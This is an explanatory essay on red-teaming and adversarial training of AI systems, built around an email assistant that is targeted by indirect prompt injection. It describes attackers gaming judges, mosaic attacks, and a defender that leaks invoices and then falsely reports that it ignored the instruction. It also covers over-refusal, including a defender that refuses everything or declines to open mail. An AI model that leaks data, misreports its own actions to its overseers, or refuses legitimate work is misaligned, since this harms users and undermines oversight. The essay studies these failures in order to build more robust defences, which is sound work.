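# Designing Adversarial Training and Red-Teaming That Produce Robust AI Systems

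## What adversarial training and red-teaming are, and how they get gamed

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs or situations in which an AI system fails. Adversarial training means training a system on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. Red-teaming alone doesn't change the system. It produces a list of failures, and the developer may respond by retraining the model, adding a filter, removing a feature or doing nothing. The term is sometimes used more broadly. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), for example, counts updating the model as part of red-teaming. Separating the search for failures from the response to them is useful because a team can be good at finding failures but bad at learning from them.

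For example, a user might ask an AI model with access to her mailbox to summarise the morning's messages and answer the routine ones. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction telling the assistant to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and they call it indirect when, as here, the instruction is in material the assistant reads on the user's behalf. The stranger has no authority over the assistant, but his words reach it along with everything else it has to read. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes the weakness to the failure to keep data and instructions apart.

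Such a set-up has three roles. The attacker is the person or model that looks for failures, here whoever writes the stranger's email. The defender is the model or protected system under attack, here the assistant. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether the attack succeeded. It might be a few lines of code that check the outgoing mail, or a second language model that reads the whole transcript. All three roles depend on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see and change and what counts as success. Suppose the stranger can write the body of one email, can't change the user's request or the assistant's standing instructions, and succeeds if the invoices leave the mailbox. This is close to practice, since OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post about the company's automated attacker, lists an email body among the things the attacker may control.

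### The objective, and the game it describes

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training for image classifiers as a minimum taken over worst cases. With $W$ standing for the worst case, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W(\theta, x, y)\,\big], \qquad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

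Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the right answer to it, and the loss $L$ is large when a model with parameters $\theta$ does badly. The attacker's change to the input is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The inner maximum, $W$, is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause for this model on this input. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages $W$ over the inputs the system meets, whose distribution is $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum represents training, which looks for the parameters that make this average as small as possible. Ordinary training has no inner maximum and minimises the average loss on unaltered inputs.

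For the email assistant, $x$ is the user's request together with her mailbox, $y$ is doing what she asked and nothing else, $\delta$ is the stranger's text, and $L$ is high if the invoices leave. (The plus sign is then only figurative, since the attacker inserts a message instead of adding numbers to pixels.)

If the loss is small even at the inner maximum, no allowed attack works, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. This guarantee covers only attacks in $\mathcal{S}$, so it doesn't cover a stranger who can also edit the user's calendar. It also depends on finding the maximum, or something near it. For images, Mądry and colleagues could follow the gradient, moving the pixels step by step in the direction that raised the loss and pulling the image back into the allowed set after each step. Searches from 100,000 random starting points per image ended at very similar losses. They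 took this as evidence that attacks relying on gradients would not find much worse, though they could not rule out isolated worse points. There is no comparably dependable search for emails, because the set of possible texts is enormous and words do not shift by small amounts. In practice, the "maximum" is whatever the best available attacker happens to find.

The same expression describes a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply both ideas to chatbots in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers, and a reward model scores the exchange from −1 to 1. The defender is rewarded for high scores and the attacker for low ones. Liu, Jiang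 and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's answer to any prompt scores at least zero, which they count as safe.

The argument assumes that a bare refusal always scores zero. At equilibrium, the defender's expected score cannot be negative, because the defender could then do better by refusing everything. The score cannot be negative on any single prompt either, because the attacker could then do better by sending only that prompt. This result is a good reason to train the two sides against each other, but "safe" here means safe according to the reward model, and Liu and colleagues accept that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. If the judge in the email example never checks calendar invitations, the assistant could be at an exact equilibrium and still leak invoices through them.

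### Early history

The field began with image classifiers, which Christian Szegedy and others found could be made to fail by changes too slight for a person to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced this to the networks' nearly linear behaviour. If a model multiplies $n$ inputs by weights of average magnitude $m$ and adds up the results, shifting every input by a tiny $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes very little.

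This suggested a fast attack that takes one step along the sign of the gradient. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of the images attacked in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on equal parts clean and attacked images, generating new attacks against the current version throughout training, and the error fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%, so the benefit came from aiming at the model's weak points. They described the procedure as "learning to play an adversarial game". The adversarially trained network's average confidence in its remaining errors was 81.4%.

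Three years later Mądry and colleagues trained against the many-step attack described above. Their digit classifier kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 87.3% on untouched images and 45.8% under attack, a result they called "still far from satisfactory". Network size mattered a good deal. Small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every image to the same class.

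Large-scale red-teaming of language models dates from 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used an attacking model to write questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and a separate classifier model to flag offensive replies. Given only a one-line prompt, the attacking model wrote half a million questions, of which about 18,000 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. They also proposed training the attacking model and the chatbot jointly, so that failures are repeatedly found and fixed.

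Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. When an automated harmlessness model scored the results, models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences supply the reward, became harder to attack as they grew. The other types showed no such trend. The attackers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size for any type, an early hint that measured robustness depends on who or what judges the attacks. By 2026, OpenAI was training a single attacker, GPT-Red, with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs.

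### Four ways the outcome can be exploitable

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the score's designer did not intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines it as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward and performing poorly on the true reward as a result. In red-teaming, the stand-in is the judge's verdict, and the true reward depends on whether the invoices really left. Skalse and colleagues call a stand-in unhackable if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected true reward. They show that, over the set of all possible randomised strategies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is the same whatever the agent does. We therefore can't expect a judge to be unhackable in this sense. An imperfect judge need not lead to disaster, though, because a pair of rewards can be hackable without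 the strategy that training actually produces being a bad one, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.

Sometimes the attacker fools the judge. Suppose the judge is a piece of code that counts any message to an outside address as a leak. The attacker can then succeed without hidden instructions by posing as a customer who wants a receipt. The assistant properly sends one, and the code records a successful attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on OpenAI's attacker, describes a real case. The defender was told never to use Unicode symbols or pictograms, and a program checked whether it obeyed. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which caused the program to report a violation. The paper describes such ambiguous requests as common tricks of its attackers. Human attackers also inflate the count. Ganguli and colleagues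 paid most of their crowdworkers per set of five conversations, and some of them repeatedly filled in the blanks of one template for soliciting insults. False successes distort the statistics, and if the developer trains on them, the assistant also learns to stop doing legitimate tasks such as sending receipts.

The defender can do the same. If the judge is a language model that reads only the assistant's closing report, the assistant can forward the invoices, write that it ignored a suspicious instruction, and pass. Training then reinforces both the leak and the false report. Perez and colleagues considered missed failures worse than false alarms, and noted that a classifier for hate speech will not catch misinformation. Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more failures but also produces more false alarms.

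A defender can also satisfy the judge by being evasive, without deceiving anyone. In one set-up tested by Ganguli and colleagues, the system sampled sixteen replies from a model and kept the two that an automated scorer rated least harmful. Models in this set-up were the hardest to attack at every size, but they tended to resist attacks by being evasive. If training rewards refusal, it will produce an email assistant that never leaks an invoice because it refuses to open the mail.

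Even when the judge scores every attack correctly, red-teaming can teach little because the attacker keeps repeating itself. Perez and colleagues also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, and at its most aggressive setting it drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the attacker repeats nearly the same successful attack because it overfits to its reward. Wallace and colleagues often saw attacks collapse into a narrow class when they trained against a single defender. The attacks that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever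 topic they started from.

In the email case, the attacker might discover that messages posing as the IT department work, and write ten thousand of them. The developer learns nothing new after the first few. If the assistant is training too, it may learn to block these messages while the attacker keeps sending them, and the scores settle down. This can look like a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone, but the scores have settled only because both sides stopped trying new strategies.

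The last failure can occur even with an accurate judge and an active attacker, when the defender learns to resist only the attacks it saw. Mądry and colleagues found that when they allowed large changes to the pixels and trained image networks on the one-step attack, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of examples that attack produces and had no robustness against the many-step version. Wallace and colleagues describe the same danger for language models. Collections of attacks from human testers, prompted models and real use are limited in size, and a model can quickly fit their patterns while remaining open to an adaptive attack, one adjusted to the particular defence it faces. An assistant trained on thousands of emails that all tell it to ignore its previous instructions may learn to recognise the phrase, but still send out the invoices when the stranger words his demand as a dull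 note about accounting procedure. In terms of the objective, the developer has minimised the loss very well, but against a maximum taken over only a small part of $\mathcal{S}$.

Most of these failures look like progress because they lower the attack success rate, the figure usually reported. Here it means the share of attempts on which the attacker succeeds. The rate falls when the assistant becomes robust, but also when it deceives the judge, learns to block the one trick the attacker keeps repeating, or memorises the attacks it trained on.

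### What a useful outcome is

An outcome is useful when the defender withstands new attacks and still does its job, and the judge's verdicts are correct. For the email assistant, this means that an attacker who had no part in the training and works within the threat model fails to get the invoices out, the user still gets her summary and routine replies, and a person checking the logs finds no leak when the judge reports none. The defender's ability to do its job is easy to neglect because a leak test does not measure it. OpenAI points out that a model which does less is naturally harder to attack, and that this "is not useful robustness". Wallace and colleagues therefore reward their defenders for both resisting the attack and completing the original task.

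An automated judge can't easily match the truth when people disagree about what the truth is. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 transcripts for how far the attacker had succeeded in making the assistant "say something bad". With the original attacker's rating included, agreement measured by Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect, was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Excluding the attacker's rating raised it to 0.55 at most. If careful readers agree no better than this, an automated judge has little agreed truth to match. Part of the disagreement surely comes from the question, since "something bad" is much vaguer than "the invoices reached an outside address". Developers can make judging considerably easier if, before training starts, they define the threat model in terms of events that can be checked in a log.

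## Setting the rules and payoffs

An attacker trained with reinforcement learning learns to do whatever earns it reward within the limits the designer sets. The designer therefore has to specify the limits and rewards before training starts, and some natural choices produce a defender that is safe but useless.

### Writing the threat model

A threat model for training has to settle what the attacker controls, what it sees, how many tries it has and what counts as a win. For the email assistant, a fuller version might read:

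1. The attacker writes up to three emails in the course of a working day. It can't change the user's requests, the assistant's standing instructions, the calendar or anyone else's mail.
2. It sees the replies that the assistant sends to its own address, and nothing else in the mailbox.
3. It has ten tries, each against a fresh copy of the mailbox.
4. It wins a try if, by the end of the day, the log of outgoing mail shows that the contents of an invoice have reached an outside address without the user having asked for this. Getting an ordinary reply is not a win.

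Designers often let a training attacker see far more than a real one would. OpenAI reports that the attacker it used to harden its Atlas browser agent can test an injection in a simulator while still reasoning, and then see the target's full reasoning and actions. This extra information makes the attacker stronger and so more useful for training. But the resulting success rate probably overstates how often a real attacker, who lacks that information, would succeed, so designers benefit from writing separate threat models for training and reporting.

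An attacker's chance of success can rise quickly with the number of tries. If an attack works 2% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten tries and 87% in a hundred. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested their attacker by letting it write ten prompts for each harmful request and counting a success if any of them worked.

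Line 4 covers the whole day rather than each reply separately because of mosaic attacks. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines these in a formal threat model with two tests of harm, one for a single prompt and answer and one for the complete exchange. In a mosaic attack, every turn passes the first test but the complete exchange fails the second. For example, a stranger might ask in one email which suppliers the company uses, in another when it usually pays them, and in a third for a reference number. Each reply looks like routine business, so a rule that checks replies one at a time would pass all three.

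The threat model should also state what the defender sees. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues prove that a defender that looks only at the current message can't always guarantee both zero failures and some helpfulness. If the same message completes a mosaic after one history and is a reasonable request after another, such a defender must refuse both to rule out failure, because it can't tell them apart. Looking at a fixed number of recent messages doesn't solve this in general, since the message that distinguishes the two cases may be older. Under some further assumptions, a running record of the safety-relevant history can be enough. Tracking $m$ fragments may take $2^m$ distinct states, but storing the current state takes only $m$ bits of memory.

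### The safety theorem and its proof

With the rules in place, the designer needs payoffs. Liu and colleagues, whose training method is named Self-RedTeam, start from the zero-sum game described earlier, in which a refusal scores 0. An unsafe answer scores −1, and any other safe answer scores between 0 and 1. Let $V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ stand for the defender's average score when the attacker chooses prompts by the strategy $\pi_A$ and the defender answers them by the strategy $\pi_D$. The defender wants $V$ high and the attacker wants it low, so a Nash equilibrium $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$ satisfies

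$$V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D) \;\le\; V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_A, \pi_D^*) \quad \text{for all } \pi_A, \pi_D$$

The theorem is that at such an equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts the attacker never sends. The two inequalities turn the earlier sketch into a proof by contradiction. If some prompt $y^0$ drew an unsafe answer, an attacker that sent only $y^0$ would hold the defender's score to −1, so by the right-hand inequality the equilibrium score would be at most −1. But the defender could score 0 against the equilibrium attacker by refusing everything, which contradicts the left-hand inequality.

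The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Language models usually sample their answers, and then the proof shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0, a weakness that Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC*. Suppose that on one prompt the defender gives a good answer, worth 1, 70% of the time and leaks, worth −1, the other 30%, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An attacker that can hold the defender to 0 with other prompts has no reason to send this one, so the defender loses nothing by leaking on it. The game can therefore be at a Nash equilibrium even though the defender would leak 30% of the time on this prompt.

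Wen and colleagues address this by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best available response to every possible prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. The defender would then have no chance of giving an unsafe response, because it could raise its score by refusing instead. This guarantee is stronger but harder to achieve through training, because the defender trains only on the prompts it receives. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models, so they approximate it by training each side in turn while freezing the other.

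Even the original theorem assumes unrestricted strategies, as well as a true equilibrium and a correct judge, neither of which training can guarantee. The proof uses an attacker that can always send $y^0$ and a defender that can always refuse. In practice, Liu and colleagues require the attacker to preserve the intent of a prompt it is given and discourage the defender from refusing harmless requests. They treat these requirements as limits on the allowed strategies and claim that the theorem applies unchanged. It seems to need a small repair, since the defender can no longer fall back on refusing everything. The proof can often use a defender that refuses only where it would otherwise be unsafe. Either way, the guarantee covers only the attackers that the limits allow.

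### When refusing everything is an equilibrium

A defender that refuses everything scores 0 against every attacker. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, show that it can be one half of a Nash equilibrium, so that training could converge exactly as hoped and leave a model that does nothing. Their result has a condition. The attacker's mix of prompts must be such that no defender can earn a positive expected score against it:

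$$\max_{\pi_D} V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D) = 0$$

Under this condition, the defender has nothing to gain by answering, and the attacker can't push a refusing defender's score below 0. To motivate the condition, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues consider attackers that stay close to a reference attacker, which concentrates on prompts where no answer scores higher than a refusal. Closeness alone doesn't guarantee the condition, because their lemma allows the defender's expected score to change by as much as $2\delta$ when a share $\delta$ of the attacker's probability moves to other prompts. They therefore impose the condition separately.

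The condition is less contrived than it may sound, because an attacker that is free to choose its prompts has every reason to meet it. Suppose that a harmful prompt pays the defender 0 for refusing and −1 for complying, and that a benign prompt pays 0 for refusing and +1 for helping. The defender's expected scores are then:

| Defender | Attacker sends only harmful prompts | Designer fixes half the prompts as benign |
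|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Answers everything | −1 | 0 |
| Refuses harmful prompts, helps with benign ones | 0 | 0.5 |

A capable defender can earn 1 on each benign prompt, so an attacker that is free to choose its prompts sends only harmful ones. A defender that refuses everything then loses no reward, and the rewards don't favor a defender that can tell harmful prompts from benign ones. If the designer fixes half the prompts as benign, the defender that can tell them apart earns an average of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 per prompt, while the one that refuses everything still earns 0.

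Self-RedTeam does fix the mix of harmful and benign prompts. Half of its starting prompts are benign, and the attacker rewrites some of these to look dangerous while remaining harmless. Its rewards also differ from those in the theorem, which weakens the objection. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its reply is harmless, and a second amount depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. The attacker gets the opposite. Suppose, for illustration, that the amounts are 2 and 1. The defender then earns 3 for refusing a harmful prompt or helping with a benign one, but only 1 for refusing a benign one. If the defender always refused, the attacker would switch to benign prompts, and the defender could then raise its score from 1 to 3 by helping. Always refusing is therefore not an equilibrium under these payoffs, even if the attacker is free to choose which kind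 of prompt to send. This depends on the relative size of the two amounts, however. If they were equal, a harmful reply to a benign prompt would score 0, the same as a refusal.

Fixing the mix causes a problem when hostile and innocent messages look alike. Suppose four out of five emails with a certain wording come from real customers and the fifth from a thief. With the payoffs in the table, answering them all earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average and refusing them all earns 0, so the best defender answers them all and leaks to the thief every time. The safety theorem doesn't prevent this, because the attacker no longer controls all the prompts and the score depends on an intention that the defender can't see. If a leak scores $-L$ instead of −1, the defender should answer only when the chance that the sender is hostile is below $1/(1+L)$. With $L = 99$, that means below 1%. The value of $L$ sets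 how many useful replies offset one leak, so whoever picks the payoffs would do well to choose it deliberately.

*Reflections and Fragments* proposes having no exchange rate between safety and helpfulness. Its basic game scores only malicious exchanges, so always refusing is an equilibrium without any special condition on the attacker, as long as constant refusal never causes harm itself. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues therefore consider only defenders that never fail, and look for the one with the highest worst-case helpfulness on benign exchanges. That order of priorities is right when the harm is something like a leaked signing key. It may be too strict for routine correspondence, where one thief who can't be told apart from four customers is enough to deny them all an answer. The paper's trained defenders became more resistant, but refusals of harmless requests on WildJailbreak, a public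 set of harmful and harmless prompts, rose from 1.4% to 6.7% for one model and from 0.1% to 10.6% for another.

### Should one side's gain be the other's loss?

Paulus and colleagues argue that the game should not be zero-sum, because the two sides' aims are not exact opposites. In AdvGame, their training method, the defender should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. If the attacker's reward is simply the defender's loss, the attacker wins whenever it gets the defender to produce gibberish, since gibberish neither complies nor deflects. Paulus and colleagues think this makes the attacker's task too easy, so training will miss the equilibrium and leave a defender that isn't robust.

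They swap the two goals instead. On a harmful request AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender complies, and on a benign one when the defender deflects. The attacker thus earns its reward by getting the defender to mistake one kind of request for the other. To see the difference, score compliance and deflection from 0 to 1 and take a harmful request. Full compliance scores 1 for compliance and 0 for deflection, while gibberish scores 0 for both. A zero-sum attacker earns the negative of the deflection score, which is 0 either way, so it has no reason to prefer a real jailbreak to nonsense. The AdvGame attacker earns 1 for the jailbreak and nothing for the nonsense. (AdvGame actually compares pairs of attempts and does not score them one by one, but the incentive is the same.)

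This seems right, but an attacker that earns nothing when the defender produces gibberish won't look for inputs that cause it, so training may miss messages that break the defender. For the email assistant, the threat model should decide whether such failures count as wins for the attacker. If a stranger could do real damage by stalling the assistant all morning, stalling should count as a win. AdvGame's defenders did better than Self-RedTeam's on most of the safety tests, but this doesn't show which payoffs work better. AdvGame also gave the attacker and the defender separate parameters and used a different kind of judge, and the main ablations do not test the zero-sum payoffs separately.

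OpenAI's description of GPT-Red suggests that its setup also departs from the zero-sum form. Defenders earn reward for finishing their task as well, so one that ignores an injection but summarizes the text badly gets less reward. The attacker gains nothing in that case, because it is rewarded only for a valid failure, such as a successful injection.

Any payoff scheme also needs to reward the attacker for staying on topic, or it will drift to easier targets. In AdvGame, an attack that changes the meaning of the original request never beats one that keeps it. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) multiplies the attack reward by a relevance score. The reward is $a(c+d)/200$, where $a$, $c$ and $d$ rate how on-topic, harmful and detailed the answer is, each from 0 to 10. An answer with full marks for harm and detail ($c = d = 10$) that is barely on topic ($a = 2$) earns 0.2 out of 1, whereas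 a plain average of the three scores would give it 0.73.

### Paying the attacker in regret

Gibberish is one example of a wider problem, which is that an attacker can lower the defender's score by making the task impossible. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, met it when they trained agents to find their way through mazes that an adversary built. An adversary that earned the negative of the agent's score had an incentive to wall off the goal, and the agent learned little from such mazes. Their method, PAIRED, adds a reference player that attempts the same maze. The adversary's reward is the regret, the gap between the reference player's score and the agent's:

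$$\text{regret} = U(\text{reference player}) - U(\text{agent})$$

In an impossible maze, both score 0 and the adversary earns nothing. It earns the most when a maze can be solved but the agent fails. If quicker solutions score higher, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the agent can't yet solve, so the mazes get harder as the agent improves.

The same idea carries over to the email assistant. Let 1 stand for finishing the user's task without a leak, 0 for not finishing it and −1 for a leak:

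| What the attacker sends | Reference player | Defender | Attacker's zero-sum reward | Attacker's regret reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An injection that both resist | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| So much junk that nobody could finish the task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An odd but legitimate request that the defender refuses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An injection that only the defender obeys | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

A zero-sum attacker that can't find a working injection does better by sending junk, which scores 0, than by sending an injection that fails, which scores −1. If the attacker's reward is regret instead, it gets nothing for junk and a positive reward for exposing an unnecessary refusal.

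Judging by regret also penalises a defender that refuses everything. Dennis and colleagues compare two policies across two environments. The first policy scores 0 in both environments, and the second scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. The first has the better worst-case score, 0 against −1, but its worst regret is 100, while the second's is only 1. They prove that minimising the worst regret always selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that success and failure are clearly separated.

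In their experiments, agents trained with PAIRED solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%, while agents trained against the zero-sum adversary solved them in 10% and 0%. These tests used small grid worlds where the environment supplies an exact score, so the results are better evidence for the reasoning about incentives than for how well the method would work on language models.

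A suitable reference player is hard to find. True regret compares the defender with the best possible policy, but *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that this policy is generally not available. PAIRED uses a second learner instead. On tasks that are hard but possible, this learner may also fail at first, so the measured regret is 0 and none of the players learns anything. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem. Training a fresh expert for every task would give a better estimate but leave little computing power for training the agent itself. A developer whose defender is already its most capable model has no obvious stronger player to use as the reference.

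A reference player can also cause problems by knowing more than the defender. If it can tell the thief's email from the customer's and the defender can't, the defender's regret on those emails never falls to zero, however well the defender learns. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that an adversary rewarded for regret ends up choosing only cases where the agent can't reduce its regret, and learning stops even though the agent could still improve on other cases.

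For prompt injection, an easy substitute is to run the same assistant on the same mailbox without the attacker's message. If the assistant finishes the task, the task was at least possible before the attack. This check works when the attacker's text leaves the rest of the mailbox usable, but fails when the attack itself makes the task impossible, as the junk does.

Another option uses no reference player. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* discusses a score called learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of attempts on which the agent succeeds. The score is 0 for tasks the agent always or never solves and peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. That suits a curriculum of mazes, but it is a poor reward for an attacker. An injection that works every time makes $p$ 0, so it scores 0, the same as an impossible task. One that works once in a hundred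 tries scores about 0.01, though the developer may need to know about a 1% leak rate. Since the mail log already records whether an invoice got out, it is probably simpler to reward the email attacker for leaks and for refusals of legitimate requests, and to use the clean run only to discard tasks that were impossible from the start.

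## Building a judge that neither side can exploit

Rewarding the email attacker for leaks and needless refusals works only if the judge can recognise both. Every judge makes some mistakes, and because most attempts in a red-teaming campaign fail, even a low error rate can produce more false successes than real ones.

Suppose the attacker makes 10,000 attempts on the assistant and 10 of them really succeed. The judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. It then reports 9 real successes and about 200 false ones (2% of 9,990). Of these 209 or so reported successes, only 4% are real. This percentage is the judge's precision. If a share $\pi$ of attempts really succeed, and the judge catches a share $r$ of the successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the failures, then

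$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

When successes are rare, precision depends far more on $f$ than on $r$. Catching all ten successes would raise it only from 4.3% to 4.8%, but cutting $f$ from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 31%.

Having a second judge check the flagged attempts helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first judge's. With the same error rates, it keeps about 8 of the 9 real successes and 4 of the 200 false ones, so precision rises to about 67%. But if the same features mislead both judges, and the second wrongly confirms half of the first one's false alarms, about 100 false successes remain and precision is only 7.5%.

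### Why search finds the judge's mistakes

The example assumes that attempts run into the judge's errors at random. An attacker that searches hard will produce more false successes than this, even if nobody designed it to fool the judge. An attack that generates 100 replies and keeps the worst gives the judge 100 chances to err, so false successes build up over repeated tries, just as real ones do. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the attacker gets the same reward for a false alarm as for a real leak, and it shifts towards whichever is easier to get. As the defender improves, real leaks become harder to find, and the judge's mistakes become the easier source of reward.

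Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much can depend on the judge. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and compared several ways of judging the replies. One attack translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% under a keyword check, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% under a model judge with a written rubric. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final replies had merely translated the request back into English. The researchers also put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each, with no attack. The keyword check reported a success on every request, and the rubric judge on half of them.

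Without human labels for each reply, this disagreement can't show how often the rubric judge was wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides human labels for 6,642 replies that one model judge had flagged as harmful, from five attacks on four open-weight models. The labellers agreed that 1,437 of the replies (22%) were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) One of the attacks, best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request and selects the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Human labellers also did not consistently rate replies as more harmful after further optimisation.

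The researchers also used these labels to give four other judges a balanced set of the flagged replies, half harmful and half not. Many did little better than guessing. A judge that is right half the time on a balanced set flags real and false successes equally often, so using it as the second check in the example above would leave precision at 4%. The result may not hold for ordinary replies, since every reply in this sample had already convinced one judge, but those are the replies a second check receives.

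### The kinds of judge and their weak points

When a forbidden action leaves a trace, a program that checks for the trace is usually the best judge. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, set in simulated offices, banks and travel agencies. For each attacker goal, a short function checks the state of the environment to see whether, say, a security code has gone to the attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the assistant might also hijack the judge.

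A program checks only the condition its author wrote, however, and the condition may be wrong. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, counts any call to one of the attacker's tools as a success, although several of these tools do nothing harmful. They attribute their own defence's 16% attack success rate on that benchmark to such cases. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four of five prompt-injection benchmarks rely mainly on this sort of yes-or-no matching, and recommends examining all of the agent's actions, not only the final state.

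Designers can make the success condition stricter. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a test about bribing a witness counts as a success only if the agent has sent both a coaching email and a payment, with content that connects the two. This removes many false alarms but misses a half-completed bribe. Designers can also test the condition before using it. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) rejects a case if the success condition is incomplete or the framework can't check it, and runs a trial to catch faults such as a condition that is already true before the agent acts.

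Harmful advice leaves no trace in a log, so someone or something has to read it. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) replaced the keyword check with a rubric that a model fills in. The model records whether the reply refuses ($r = 1$ if it does, 0 otherwise), and how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that agrees to help but says nothing specific or convincing. A reply with $s = 4$ and $c = 3$ scores 0.625, which counts as a success at a threshold of 0.5. The rubric's instruction to "err on the side of giving higher scores" reduces missed successes but adds false alarms, which make the rubric risky to search against.

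Structure does seem to help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each one. On the first dataset it agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the StrongREJECT rubric. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did worst on that dataset by F1 score, which combines precision with the share of successes caught. On the second dataset the JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but its precision was only 64.7%. JADES and the first dataset come from the same researchers, which might favour it, but it led on the second dataset too. JADES's lowest false-alarm rate was still 3.9%. In the campaign of 10,000 attempts, that would produce about 390 false successes alongside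 at most 10 real ones.

In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the worse of two replies, so it doesn't have to keep to an absolute scale. AdvGame uses this method to reward the attacker and defender during training. It is less suitable for counting successful attacks, because the judge must pick one reply as worse even when both are harmless. It can also be manipulated. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) describes earlier work in which "null models", which give the same output whatever the question, won surprisingly many comparisons. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences on 13 judge models and found both single-reply scoring and pairwise comparison vulnerable. No defence was best on robustness, ordinary accuracy and cost together.

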